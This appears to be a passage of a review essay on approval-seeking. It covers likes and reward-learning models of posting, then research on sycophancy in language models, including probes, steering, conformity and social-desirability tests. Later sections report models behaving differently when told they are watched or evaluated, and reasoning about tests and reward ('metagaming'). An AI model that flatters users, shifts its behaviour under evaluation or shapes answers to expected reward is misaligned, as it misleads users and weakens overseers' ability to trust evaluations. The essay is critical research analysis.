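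The record also often contains only a post's final total of likes, so some of them may have arrived after the user had posted again, and it doesn't distinguish a close friend's like from a stranger's. But it lets researchers follow approval and behaviour together for months or years, which no laboratory experiment on flattery has done. Likes influence how soon people post again and, slightly, what they post. It is much less clear whether people work out in advance what will bring them likes.

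### More likes, shorter waits

A rat that can press a lever whenever it wants presses faster when food arrives at a higher rate. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people post pictures in the same way. The theory they borrowed from animal research balances two costs. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing likes, and waiting costs more when likes are plentiful. They write the net reward of a post as:

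δ = R − C/τ − Aτ

R is the number of likes the post received, and τ is the time since the previous post. C is how much effort posting takes this user, and A is the average net reward per unit of time that the user has come to expect. As the wait gets longer, the effort term C/τ shrinks and the loss from missed likes, Aτ, grows. Their sum is smallest when τ = √(C/A), so a user whose average reward quadruples should wait half as long between posts.

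Users in this model find the best wait by trial and error rather than by calculating it. When a user waits longer than last time, her later waits become shorter if the net reward is worse than usual and longer if it is better.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to 851,946 Instagram posts by 2,039 people. Because some people make money on Instagram or buy fake likes, the researchers also studied 2,127 members of three discussion forums, on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where this is less likely. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, a difference of roughly eight hours, when their average reward was high by their own standards than when it was low. The differences on the forums were 8%, 16% and 18%. The learning model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady pace regardless of likes.

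These data alone do not show that likes make people post sooner. Someone on holiday may take better photographs and also have more to post, so likes and posts would rise together even if she never looked at the likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes seemed to come from other participants, but the experimenters controlled them. Each post received 0–9 likes in one half of the session and 10–19 in the other, and the order varied between participants.

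Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013). They averaged about 12 posts each, or one every two minutes, so the difference was about 13 seconds. This is good evidence that likes affect the pace of posting, because the experimenters set the number of likes without regard to what anyone posted. People who reported having more Instagram followers were less affected by the number of likes, perhaps because they were used to getting them.

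However, the experiment does not show why participants posted faster. A participant who gets 15 likes for a meme may simply enjoy the session more. She may also conclude that the audience shares her sense of humour and decide to post more of the same, which would be a small tactic. Lindström and colleagues' model includes a small term for people posting sooner when their average reward is high, regardless of what they have learned about which pace works best. So even in the model, trial and error does not account for all of the speeding up.

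### Adding habit to the model

Lindström and colleagues compared a model of reward learning with one in which people post at a steady pace. But a person's pace can also persist for a while and then change for reasons unrelated to likes. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) built models that allow for this and fitted them to posts on Twitter (now X). The users had taken wellbeing surveys on a University of Pennsylvania website and volunteered their Twitter names.

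The researchers excluded retweets and merged posts made within five minutes of each other, since the first would have had little time to collect likes. They used at most a year of posts from each user and kept only users with at least 80 posts, which left 2,696 people and 684,943 posts. They first explored the data of 1,138 of these people (the discovery sample), then preregistered their analysis by publishing the plan before running it on the other 1,558 (the confirmatory sample). A typical user posted about every two days and averaged about one like per post.

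Turner and colleagues compared seven models of what determines the wait before the next post:

- a fixed pace;
- a pace that gradually rises or falls, for reasons unrelated to likes;
- habit alone, in which users repeat their recent pace;
- reward learning alone, in two versions;
- reward learning combined with habit, also in two versions.

In the first version of each reward-learning model, users adjust their expectations at the same speed whether a post gets more or fewer likes than expected. The second version has a separate speed for each case.

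The habit part of the combined model is a running average of the user's own waits:

H ← H + a(τ − H)

In this equation, which does not include likes, H is the user's habitual wait and τ is their latest wait. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the habit follows recent behaviour. If a is close to 0, the habit reflects a long history of posting, and if it is close to 1, the habit reflects little more than the last wait.

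The reward part applies the reward-learning formula to likes:

E ← E + b(L − E)

E is the number of likes the user expects, L is the number the latest post received, and b is the speed of learning. This part calls for a wait of C/E, where C again reflects the cost of posting quickly. Twice as many expected likes therefore mean half the wait. The combined model takes a weighted average of the two parts:

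W = wH + (1 − w)C/E

W is the average wait before the next post, and actual waits vary randomly around it. The habit weight w lies between 0 and 1. When w is 0, only expected likes matter, and when it is 1, only the user's recent pace does.

Suppose two users each expect 10 likes per post and post every two days, so H = 2 and C = 20. The first has a habit weight of 0.2 and the second 0.8. Their likes then fall permanently by half. For simplicity, assume both users already expect only 5 likes, so the reward part of the wait is now 20 ÷ 5 = 4 days. The first user's next wait averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 days, and the second user's averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 days.

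The habit part then begins to follow these longer waits. With a = 0.5, the average waits develop like this:

| Wait after the likes fall | Habit weight 0.2 | Habit weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.60 days | 2.40 days |
| Second | 3.76 days | 2.56 days |
| Third | 3.86 days | 2.70 days |
| Eleventh | 4.00 days | 3.44 days |
| Twenty-first | 4.00 days | 3.81 days |

The second user takes about two months to get close to a four-day wait. In this model, habit delays the response to likes but prevents it only if the habit weight is exactly 1.

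The combined models fitted best in both samples, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. The version with two learning speeds fitted best in the discovery sample, but the simpler version fitted best in the confirmatory sample, so there is little evidence that people learn differently from good and bad news about their posts. The combined models also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model, and they still fitted best when the researchers counted retweets instead of likes as the reward.

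The best of seven models may still describe people poorly, so Turner and colleagues checked whether the models could reproduce a pattern that reward learning should cause: people post again sooner after an unusually popular post. In the confirmatory sample, a post that beat the user's recent average by one standard deviation shortened the wait before the next post by 0.031 standard deviations. The researchers then generated artificial posting records with each model. The three models without reward learning did not produce this effect, so none of them can fully explain the behavior.

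The combined model produced the effect, but at 0.011 it was only about a third of the size in the real data. The simpler of the two models with reward learning alone overshot, at 0.050. Turner and colleagues accept that their winning model underestimates how strongly people respond to likes, and they mention planning among the processes it may lack. This check was not preregistered, but the shortfall is large enough to matter, because the model that predicted people's waits better than its rivals still missed much of their response to approval.

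### Frequent posters, age and gender

If habits form through repetition, people who post more often should have stronger ones. Frequent posters had higher habit weights in Turner and colleagues' confirmatory sample, but the relationship was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in a user's average wait between posts went with a habit weight 0.108 standard deviations lower, so posting frequency accounts for about 1% of the variation in habit weight. The difference shrank to 0.070 standard deviations when the researchers controlled for the number of posts each user had contributed.

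Frequent posters also had a lower a, meaning that their pace depended on a longer series of past waits (β = 0.245). This relationship is stronger, but part of it may arise because the series is measured in posts rather than days. Ten posts cover two days for someone who posts five times a day and a month for someone who posts every three days. Much more can happen in a month to change a person's pace, so a steady pace over ten posts is less surprising for a frequent poster.

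How often people posted was not reliably related to how fast they updated their expected likes. According to the model, then, frequent posters notice changes in their likes about as quickly as other people do, but those changes affect their behavior slightly less.

Older users also had higher habit weights (β = 0.062, 95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.113). The standard deviation of age was 14 years, so a 50-year-old's habit weight would on average be only 0.06 standard deviations above a 36-year-old's. Men's habit weights were about 0.10 standard deviations higher than women's. (The paper prints this difference as 1.03, but its interval of −0.206 to 0.001, which has men and women in the opposite order, shows that the decimal point is misplaced.) The gender difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect in one predicted direction.

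Turner and colleagues conclude that reward learning influences younger people and women more. This may be true on average, but it barely helps predict how any one person behaves. With a difference of 0.10, a randomly chosen man would have a higher habit weight than a randomly chosen woman about 53% of the time. Wellbeing had no detectable relationship with habit weight.

Anderson and Wood measured habit more directly. They asked 121 Facebook users how much they posted "automatically" or "before I realize I am doing so", then followed their 1,907 posts for a week. Assistants checked the pages about every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m., so the researchers knew how many reactions arrived and when. People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a post that got more likes and loves. One standard deviation more reactions reduced their wait by 0.34 on the study's logarithmic scale.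 For people with strong habits, it increased the wait by 0.13, which was not significantly different from zero.

Habitual posters said feedback mattered to them at least as much as other users said it did, and they were at least as likely to predict that good feedback would make them post more. This poses a problem for Kruglanski and Szumowska's view that practised behaviour continues to serve a goal, because habitual posters apparently had the goal of being liked, but it did not control when they posted. A defender of that view could answer that they were posting to pass the time or keep in touch, but would then have to explain why the posters' stated interest in feedback had so little effect.

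However, habitual posters may not be simply insensitive to likes. Anderson and Wood counted a habit as strong at the level of someone who posts once a day, but the average participant posted almost 16 times a week. Their published coefficients imply that people one standard deviation above the average in habit would wait longer after a popular post, by 0.44 on the same scale. One possible reason is that, if only reactions that arrive before the next post count, a longer wait gives a post more time to collect them. This matters most for people who post several times a day, and it could hide a real tendency to post sooner after a success. Another possible reason is that users may tactically leave a popular post at the top of their page for a while before posting again.

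Changes to Facebook's design provide evidence that does not depend on counting likes. On 20 April 2007, Facebook gave friends' posts more prominence and added a prompt inviting users to describe what they were doing. Anderson and Wood compared 5,319 people's posts in the month before the change and the month after. People who had been posting about once a week now waited roughly 10% less time between posts, while daily posters waited about 43% longer. The two groups showed no comparable difference around three arbitrary dates a month later, and the frequent posters returned to their old pace in the following months. Anderson and Wood (2021) had also found that a 2008 redesign slowed only frequent, habitual users.

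As far as anyone knows, the redesign did not make posts less popular, so a learner who responds only to likes would have had no reason to slow down. Disrupted habits explain the slowdown better, because the page itself had been the cue. But a new layout also slows down people who know exactly what they want to do, because they have to search for familiar buttons. The slowdown is therefore good evidence that frequent posters relied on practised routines, but weaker evidence that they were posting without a purpose.

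### Learning what to say

Research on the timing of posts leaves out most of what makes approval-seeking interesting, because a flatterer seeks approval by choosing what to say. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied whether approval changes what people say. They examined expressions of moral outrage, in which someone reacts to a perceived wrong with anger or disgust and blames or wants to punish those responsible.

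Researchers trained software to recognize outrage in tweets with 75% accuracy and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these users had tweeted about a contested nomination to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about an airline that dragged a passenger off an overbooked plane. In both groups, people who received twice as many likes and shares as usual for outrage on one day expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The analysis controlled for likes and shares on their other tweets, so the result doesn't just reflect popular people tweeting more of everything.

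The effect was small, at two or three more outraged tweets from a person who would otherwise have written 100. It was smaller still among people with a longer history of tweeting and receiving feedback. They may have formed habits, as Anderson and Wood's frequent posters seem to have done, or they may already have learned how much outrage their followers like and had little left to adjust. Either would make them less responsive to recent likes. But if their followers tired of outrage, people with a settled habit would keep expressing it, while people who had merely finished learning would start to adjust again.

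Likes also had less influence on users whose friends and followers held more extreme political views. Outrage is more common in such networks, and Brady and colleagues suggest that users there can learn what is acceptable by reading other people's posts. This would be another case of copying without reward, as in Mauter and Liljeholm's gambling task.

The same researchers then ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants read 12 tweets from an imaginary network, either mostly outraged or all neutral. They then made 30 choices between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average in both networks, and both groups chose them more often over the trials. In the second, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and participants in that network came to choose them more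 often.

These participants knew they were supposed to collect likes, and they could earn a bonus for doing so. The experiments therefore show that people who are trying to find out what an audience wants can use likes to do so, but not that likes change what people say when they have no such aim. The naval experiment on modesty had the same limitation.

The first of the 30 choices gives better evidence about planning. Participants who had read the outraged tweets were much more likely to begin with an outraged tweet, even though no one had yet rewarded them for anything in the experiment. They may have been imitating what they had just read. But they had also been told to work out what the network liked, and the outraged tweets had ten times as many likes as the neutral ones, so many participants were probably choosing what they expected to be popular. The reward-learning equations cannot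 produce such a choice, because in them a user's expectations change only after her own posts receive likes.

### Why reward learning is not yet a tactic

Turner and colleagues call reward learning "goal-directed", following a usage in theoretical research on habit. The reward part of their model stores one number, the average of past likes, and adjusts the wait between posts to match it. It does not plan, so their result should not be read as a mixture of habit and tactic. In the model, a user who discovers that automated accounts have been liking her posts goes on as before, because the number of likes has not changed.

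The combined model therefore describes a mixture of two learned processes, neither of which is a tactic. One follows the user's recent likes and the other follows her recent pace.

Real users may still have been planning. None of the seven models included planning, so the comparison could not have favoured it. A user might reason that her followers are enjoying her posts this week and decide to give them another. She would then post sooner after a popular post, as the reward learner does, and her record would look much the same. A longer record would not help distinguish planning from reward learning unless it included moments when she learned something about her audience that her past likes did not reflect.

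The model also assumes that the number of likes a post gets does not depend on how long the user waited. Turner and colleagues doubt this, since the platform's algorithm may favor users who post often, while followers may be less inclined to like every post from someone who posts too often. A user who understood this might respond to success by delaying her next post until her followers were more inclined to like it. In the model, this delay would look like a failure to respond to likes.

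People also post for reasons other than likes, such as self-expression and developing relationships, which Lindström and colleagues mention. Turner and colleagues' typical user wrote about 185 or more posts in a year and received an average of about one like per post, which suggests that likes were not the only motive. Read literally, the reward equation implies that someone who expects no likes will never post again, because C/E becomes infinite as E approaches zero. But people who post complaints to a railway company or a record of their lunch evidently have other reasons for posting.

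The word "habit" also needs care, because the habit part of the model contains no cue, such as a phone on the table or a quiet moment on the train. It gives a high weight to anyone whose pace of posting stays similar for a while, whatever the reason. A campaign worker who posts constantly during an election and then rarely for months would look habitual in both periods. A musician who posts every Friday because she has decided that her fans like a predictable schedule would also look habitual, even if she reconsiders that schedule every week.

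## Psychological distinctions tested on language models

Records of likes show what people posted and how others responded, but not what happened in between. Language models are easier to study in this respect because, if a developer publishes a model, researchers can read every number it computes while producing an answer. They can also give it the same situation hundreds of times, changing one sentence, and it will not remember the earlier attempts. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used these advantages to look for distinctions in models that psychologists had drawn between people. They found that pleasing behaviour in models comes in separable kinds and responds to many of the cues that affect people. It is much harder to establish whether any of this behaviour depends on an expected result.

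### Three kinds of agreement in Gemma-2

People may agree with someone out of warmth, to win approval or some advantage, or to avoid a quarrel. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for these three kinds of agreement inside Gemma-2, an open language model from Google. Each kind has a counterpart in research on people, although psychologists do not use exactly these three categories, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Agreeing to win approval is what Jones called ingratiation, and agreeing to avoid a quarrel resembles the caution of people who score high on the Marlowe-Crowne scale.

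Another model wrote 948 short situations in which someone is under pressure to agree. The settings included workplaces, families and hospitals, and the pressure could be flattery, an appeal to authority or the threat of conflict. In one, a respected physician praises a patient for looking after her health, but the patient has not mentioned her doubts about the treatment.

Gemma-2 responded to every situation several times, each time instructed to play a different persona. The warm persona values harmony and accepts whatever is socially comfortable. The ingratiating one changes its position when it could gain "recognition, approval, belonging, or opportunity", and the conflict-avoiding one yields because it fears disapproval. A neutral persona is honest and balanced, and another insists on accuracy. In Sarah's place, the three agreeable personas thanked the physician and kept quiet about their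 doubts, while the neutral one thanked him and then raised questions about the treatment plan.

Another model, acting as a judge, classified each reply by which of the five personas had produced it. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its 92.2% accuracy on the accuracy-minded persona raised the average. For the three agreeable personas, accuracy averaged only about 46%, and the judge labelled the conflict-avoiding persona as the warm one about half the time. A second judge model from a different company was equally accurate overall.

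Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma-2's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and learns from labelled examples which weights best separate the categories. From layer 14 onwards, the earliest layer the researchers examined, the probes identified the persona perfectly, even in situations not in their training examples. The researchers concluded that sycophancy is a family of distinct processes that produce similar behaviour.

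### What the probes detected

The judge's 57.8% and the probes' 100% are hard to compare directly because the probes learned from about 3,000 labelled examples, while the judge had only written instructions. A classifier with the same training as the probes might have recognised the personas from their replies much more often than the judge did.

A more serious problem is that Jain and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before Gemma-2 had written anything, so the probes did not examine its replies. Every prompt for the ingratiating persona contained the same paragraph describing it, so a probe could succeed by detecting which paragraph was there. Similarly, if people read cards telling them to be warm, ingratiating or cautious, a brain scan that revealed which card each person had read would not be evidence of three different motives.

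To answer this objection, the researchers wrote 80 new situations without personas: 20 neutral ones and 20 meant to elicit each of the three kinds of agreement. New probes separated the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy (58 of 60 situations) at layer 18 and perfectly from layer 22. But each kind now had its own trigger. Someone vulnerable wanted reassurance in the warm situations, recognition or a promotion was on offer in the ingratiating ones, and someone was hostile in the conflict-avoiding ones. A probe that detected only these triggers would do just as well. The labels came from the situations, not from Gemma-2's responses, so the result could have been the same if the model had answered all 60 candidly. A simple classifier trained on the wording of the situations would show how much of the 96.7% the wording explains.

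A more informative test is whether a probe trained on the personas also works on prompts without them. Applied directly, the probe was right at most 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After Jain and colleagues corrected for the overall difference between prompts with and without personas, its accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. Gemma-2's representations of the personas and the situations therefore have something in common, but that may be only subject matter. The description of the ingratiating persona and the situations meant to elicit ingratiation both mention recognition and belonging.

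Jain and colleagues accept that the separation may reflect regularities in the text rather than "genuine motivational states". But they also infer that preference-based training makes models avoid conflict by default rather than seek approval, because the neutral persona's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoiding one in 84.7% of situations. The neutral persona is also a written role, however, that of a thoughtful and respectful person, so its activations are not Gemma-2's default. One of the three agreeable personas had to be the closest, and a cautious person may have more in common with a thoughtful one than a charmer does. Testing the claim about training would also require a comparison with a version of Gemma-2 that had not had preference-based training.

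### Removing and adding directions

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so researchers also change the activations and see what happens. They look for directions, which are patterns of change across the whole list of numbers, and remove or strengthen them while the model runs.

When Jain and colleagues removed the directions most characteristic of each persona, the effect was below 7%. This does not mean that sycophancy fell by 7%. The figure is a score:

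N = (D − R)/(F − R)

D is how much Gemma-2's next-word predictions change when the researchers remove the persona's directions at one layer. R is the change from removing the same number of random directions, and F is the change from deleting all of the layer's output. If R were 1 and F were 101, a score of 0.07 would mean that D was 8.

The low scores may arise because the same information exists in many places. The researchers removed it at one layer and one position, but the persona's description was still in the prompt, where later layers could draw on it again. Gemma-2 might therefore depend heavily on its instructions but hold several copies of them. Alternatively, the directions might be by-products with little effect on what the model writes. Jain and colleagues favour the first explanation, but the scores fit both. Either way, removing these directions is not a simple way to switch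 off ingratiation.

Adding the directions while Gemma-2 played the neutral persona had more effect. For ingratiation, it reproduced on average 98% of the shift that the persona itself caused. For warmth, it reproduced 86%, but the results varied so much between situations (with a standard deviation of 230 percentage points) that this average is hardly meaningful. The directions for ingratiation can apparently replace the written description. However, the description originally supplied the motive, much as the naval experimenters did when they told cadets to get on well with their partners.

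In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer and colleagues intervened without using personas. They compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise. For each one, they averaged the activations for examples with and without the behaviour, and took the difference between the two averages as the behaviour's direction. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that direction while a model was answering.

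Each intervention mainly changed its target behaviour. Adding the direction for false agreement made a Qwen model accept more false claims, but hardly affected its praise or its agreement with true claims. The researchers could also increase praise without increasing agreement, and smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved similarly. The directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers and separated later, while the direction for praise was nearly unrelated to either throughout.

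This result is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the probes provide. If agreement and praise came from a single process, it should be difficult to change one without changing the other. The result also means that training a model to stop accepting false claims may not reduce its flattery.

But the experimenters largely created the sycophancy they studied. They used simple questions that the models could already answer, and without intervention the models almost never accepted a false claim. They also wrote the praise into the example replies. Sycophancy that arises on its own could work differently, although Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the separation also held in unscripted conversations with several turns.

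Praise and agreement could serve the same purpose in a model even if separate mechanisms produce them. An employee uses different skills to praise a manager's plan and to agree with his politics, but she may do both to get promoted, or both from habit. To test for a shared purpose in a model, researchers could look for a direction in its activations that tracks whether the user will be pleased, remove it, and see whether praise and agreement both fall. If both fall, researchers would still have to rule out that the direction was only a cue for two separately learned responses.

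### Whether people see approval-seeking

Most experiments on sycophancy do not measure whether anyone approves of the answers. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the usual methods and found no study that measured how people perceive sycophantic answers. A common method is to ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) recounts an early result in which such questions made models change their answers 46% of the time. But a model might change its answer because it treats the question as a sign of error, and a user who was only checking would not be pleased to lose a correct answer. Batzner and colleagues suggest more modest terms, such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment", for studies that do not measure people's perceptions.

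The criticism of such tests is fair, but there was already some evidence that people approve of sycophancy. *Sweet Talkers* also describes an analysis of the human judgements used in training, which found that people often preferred sycophantic answers to truthful corrections. The analysis does not show that people recognised these answers as flattery, and they would probably have rated them lower if they had.

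Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, measured how sycophancy looks to people. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements and kept eight, which fell into three groups:

- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning assumptions;
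- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and seeming eager to please;
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

Chatbots instructed to be agreeable and flattering scored higher on all three than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. However, participants tended to see excitement as good and obsequiousness as bad. A chatbot can therefore lose approval by appearing to seek it, as Jones's transparent flatterer does. The participants were reading someone else's conversation, and bystanders notice flattery more quickly than the people it is aimed at. The users might have given lower scores for obsequiousness and enjoyed the conversation more.

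The scale has no statements about sincerity, although several of the dictionary definitions Rehani and colleagues started from mention insincerity. They removed the statements about it because the answers did not fit reliably with the rest. This makes the scale more consistent but less informative about motive. "Appeared eager to please" describes an impression, which a reader could get from a fixed greeting.

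Whether praise is excessive depends partly on who receives it. *Sycophantic Praise*, a later paper by Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), estimates how much praise each user deserves from the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability, and counts only praise beyond that amount. A five-year-old who solves a sum deserves more praise than an engineer who solves the same one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tailored its wording to the engineer but still praised the answer, writing "Great work!" and adding that an engineer would probably appreciate the straightforward arithmetic.

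By this measure, excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's, and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The rate varied much more by subject than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry.

Training could produce this difference, because a rater can easily see that praise for a wrong answer in chemistry is undeserved but may enjoy praise for a moral opinion. The task may also explain much of it, since the natural reply to a multiple-choice answer is that it is correct, while the natural reply to an essay on a moral dilemma is to comment on its quality. What counts as excessive praise is also debatable. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with each other, and somewhat less with the researchers.

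### Social desirability questionnaires

*Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Salecha and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers to a questionnaire once they had seen enough questions to infer that someone was assessing them. This resembles impression management, but the additional questions that made the test easier to recognise also gave the models more text to imitate.

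Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families descriptions of 50 invented people and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the models' answers under instructions to answer honestly with their answers under instructions to make the best possible impression.

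When the models rated statements one at a time, every model's ratings shifted in the desirable direction on all five personality traits. All 45 differences were statistically significant and similar in size to those among people told to fake. Okada and colleagues then paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and had the models choose which described the person better. Only 4 of the 45 differences remained significant in this format.

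The models evidently had the information needed to give a good impression and could use it on request. This does not show how often they do so unprompted, and the same limitation applied when Röhner and colleagues told people to fake. The success of the paired questions does not reveal a motive either. Paired questions would reduce the effect of a habit of choosing pleasant descriptions as well as they would reduce the effect of a deliberate attempt to impress, because both depend on one answer looking better than the other.

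### Agreement with a group

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, gave six recent models a version of Asch's experiment that replaced the lines with ten sentences, each missing a word. They first had each model fill in every blank 100 times to find which words it preferred. For example, GPT-6 Luna most often completed "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled" with "relentless". They then offered each model a choice of four words, either alone or after a list of other participants who had all chosen one of the less preferred words.

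When the group chose a word that the models often produced themselves, the models chose it 22 percentage points more often after hearing from one other participant and 49 points more often after hearing from ten. When the group chose a word that a model had never produced but was close in meaning to its favourite, the shift with ten participants was 30 points. For words with a very different meaning, the shift was about zero.

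Asch's students, by contrast, gave an obviously wrong answer on more than a third of the trials. The models behaved more like someone using other people's answers as evidence. Suppose a group's choice multiplies the odds of a word by ten (an invented figure). A word with a 40% chance would rise to 87%, a 5% chance would rise to 34%, and a 0.1% chance would rise to only about 1%. These gains of 47, 29 and less than 1 percentage points resemble the observed pattern. A fixed response to evidence can therefore explain why the models agreed with plausible answers and ignored implausible ones.

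Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the shift towards a model's own frequent words informational, and describe the shift towards words it had not produced as closer to normative influence. They stress that they do not claim models feel social pressure. The terms are doubtful even as labels. A close synonym is a sensible answer whether or not a model produced it in 100 attempts, so accepting it from others need not involve a wish to fit in. The group's word also appeared repeatedly in the prompt, and repetition alone might have made the models more likely to choose it. The experiment had no version in which the same words appeared without participants.

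### Public votes and performance reviews

In that experiment, no group would see the models' answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) varied whether a group would see them. The prompt placed a model in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display apples or bananas. It assigned the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that some colleagues preferred the other. A single sentence then stated either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see each person's vote.

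When four colleagues disagreed with them, four of the six models conformed more often if the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to publicity, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review, and more when it would keep working with the same colleagues. The smallest model, a version of Llama 3.1, did not respond to any of these changes.

This is the closest that experiments on models have come to the 1965 study of supervisors who could or could not be swayed. The colleagues' opinions carried the same information in the public and secret ballots, so their value as evidence cannot explain the difference between the two. The models also could not have learned during the experiment that agreement was rewarded.

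Imitation is a strong alternative explanation, however. Models learn from human writing, in which people go along with colleagues more readily when others are watching. Continuing such a story plausibly would produce the same votes without any expected benefit. The prompt did not include whether the reviewer valued agreement, so the models filled in this detail from what usually happens in offices. If the prompt added that the reviewer rewarded independent judgement, a drop in conformity would be better evidence that the vote depended on its expected result.

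The result of another experiment by Bito and colleagues looks more like a response to cues. Their prompt described past meetings in which a large majority had sided with a speaker in a green shirt, then gave the opinion of a different person in a green shirt. Three of the six models agreed with this person more often than with someone in a yellow shirt, although agreeing with a stranger because of a shirt brings no obvious benefit. But two models never agreed with either person and one showed the opposite preference, so this may not be a general tendency.

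The researchers also calculated two directions from the activations of a larger Llama model, one from the difference between public and secret ballots and the other from the difference between colleagues who had seen the room and colleagues who had not. The directions differed in the early layers, and the researchers suggest that normative and informational conformity may have different mechanisms. But one pair of prompts differed in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting. These sentences would produce different activations even if they had no effect on the model's votes. The personas in Gemma-2 raise the same difficulty, and comparing several differently worded prompts for each kind of influence would help to resolve it.

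Voting the same way as colleagues about fruit, which many people would consider polite, is also not sycophancy in the usual sense because accuracy is not at stake.

### Users and observers

Ordinary sycophancy is directed at a user, and models respond differently when an opinion is the user's own. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models agreed more with a belief when the prompt stated it in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else. A model that used opinions only as evidence would have little reason to give more weight to the user's opinion than to a third person's. The finding resembles the drawing test, in which children raised their ratings when the artist was there. In both cases, the difference could be a learned courtesy towards whoever is present.

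Models may also respond to signs that they are being tested. *Sweet Talkers* reports that Kim and Khashabi (2025) found more sycophancy when they presented a challenge as feedback in a conversation than when they framed it as an evaluation task. A model that behaved better to pass a test would produce this result. But an evaluation task also explicitly requires a judgement and involves no user to please, so it could reduce sycophancy even if the model didn't treat it as a test of itself. *Sweet Talkers* also cites work in which models trained to be warm and empathic were more sycophantic.

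Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, varied the observer more directly in 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. Each prompt said that researchers were monitoring and evaluating the debate, that an automated system was doing so, that researchers would be the audience but would not evaluate it, or that nobody was monitoring or evaluating it. Over a debate, vocabulary became about 25% more varied when the prompt said human researchers were monitoring, 22% more varied with the automated monitor, and 18% more varied with only an audience.

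Covas and Hidalgo Toledo describe this as functionally analogous to strategic action, while denying that they have shown intention. Even the analogy claims more than their results support. They measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, a ratio that tends to fall as texts get longer because common words recur. Debates with an audience had the longest messages, which may account for some of the difference. A wider vocabulary is also not flattery, and the study does not show that observers liked it better. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that descriptions of an audience change how GPT-5.2 writes, but little evidence about approval-seeking.

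### Explicit reasoning about reward

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes reason about evaluation and reward. OpenAI calls this metagaming and reports that it became elaborate in some scenarios after extensive reinforcement learning. For example, a model may correctly recognise that its alignment is being tested but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, when the right response is to refuse dangerous ones. If that conclusion determines its answer, the answer is a tactic because it depends on an expected result, even though the expectation is mistaken.

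According to the forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, models sometimes consider how their present behaviour will affect later versions of themselves. These cases are a poor model of ordinary sycophancy, because a chatbot usually doesn't need to reason about the effects of training to praise a weak essay.

Written reasoning also makes an answer tactical only if it affects the answer. The same post distinguishes between a model's ability to explain what an action would cause and whether that information influences how it acts. A model might accurately explain, when asked, that false encouragement could cost someone their savings, and still tell the next user that a hopeless business plan is excellent.

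## Where the comparison with language models fails

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that sycophancy in people and in language models is fundamentally different. They say people flatter deliberately, to advance their careers or relationships, while models agree too readily because of their training data, the objectives their developers optimised and design choices. On this view, we could assume that flattery is a tactic only in people.

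Research suggests that people often seek approval without planning to, which weakens this contrast with language models. Even Jones, who defined ingratiation as strategic, later wrote with Wortman that people rarely plan it. People copy each other's gestures without noticing, and Facebook users with strong posting habits did not post again any sooner after a popular post. Some flattery is deliberate, like that of the directors who prepared themselves to like a colleague. But parents, teachers and managers train much of the rest into people, as developers train it into language models.

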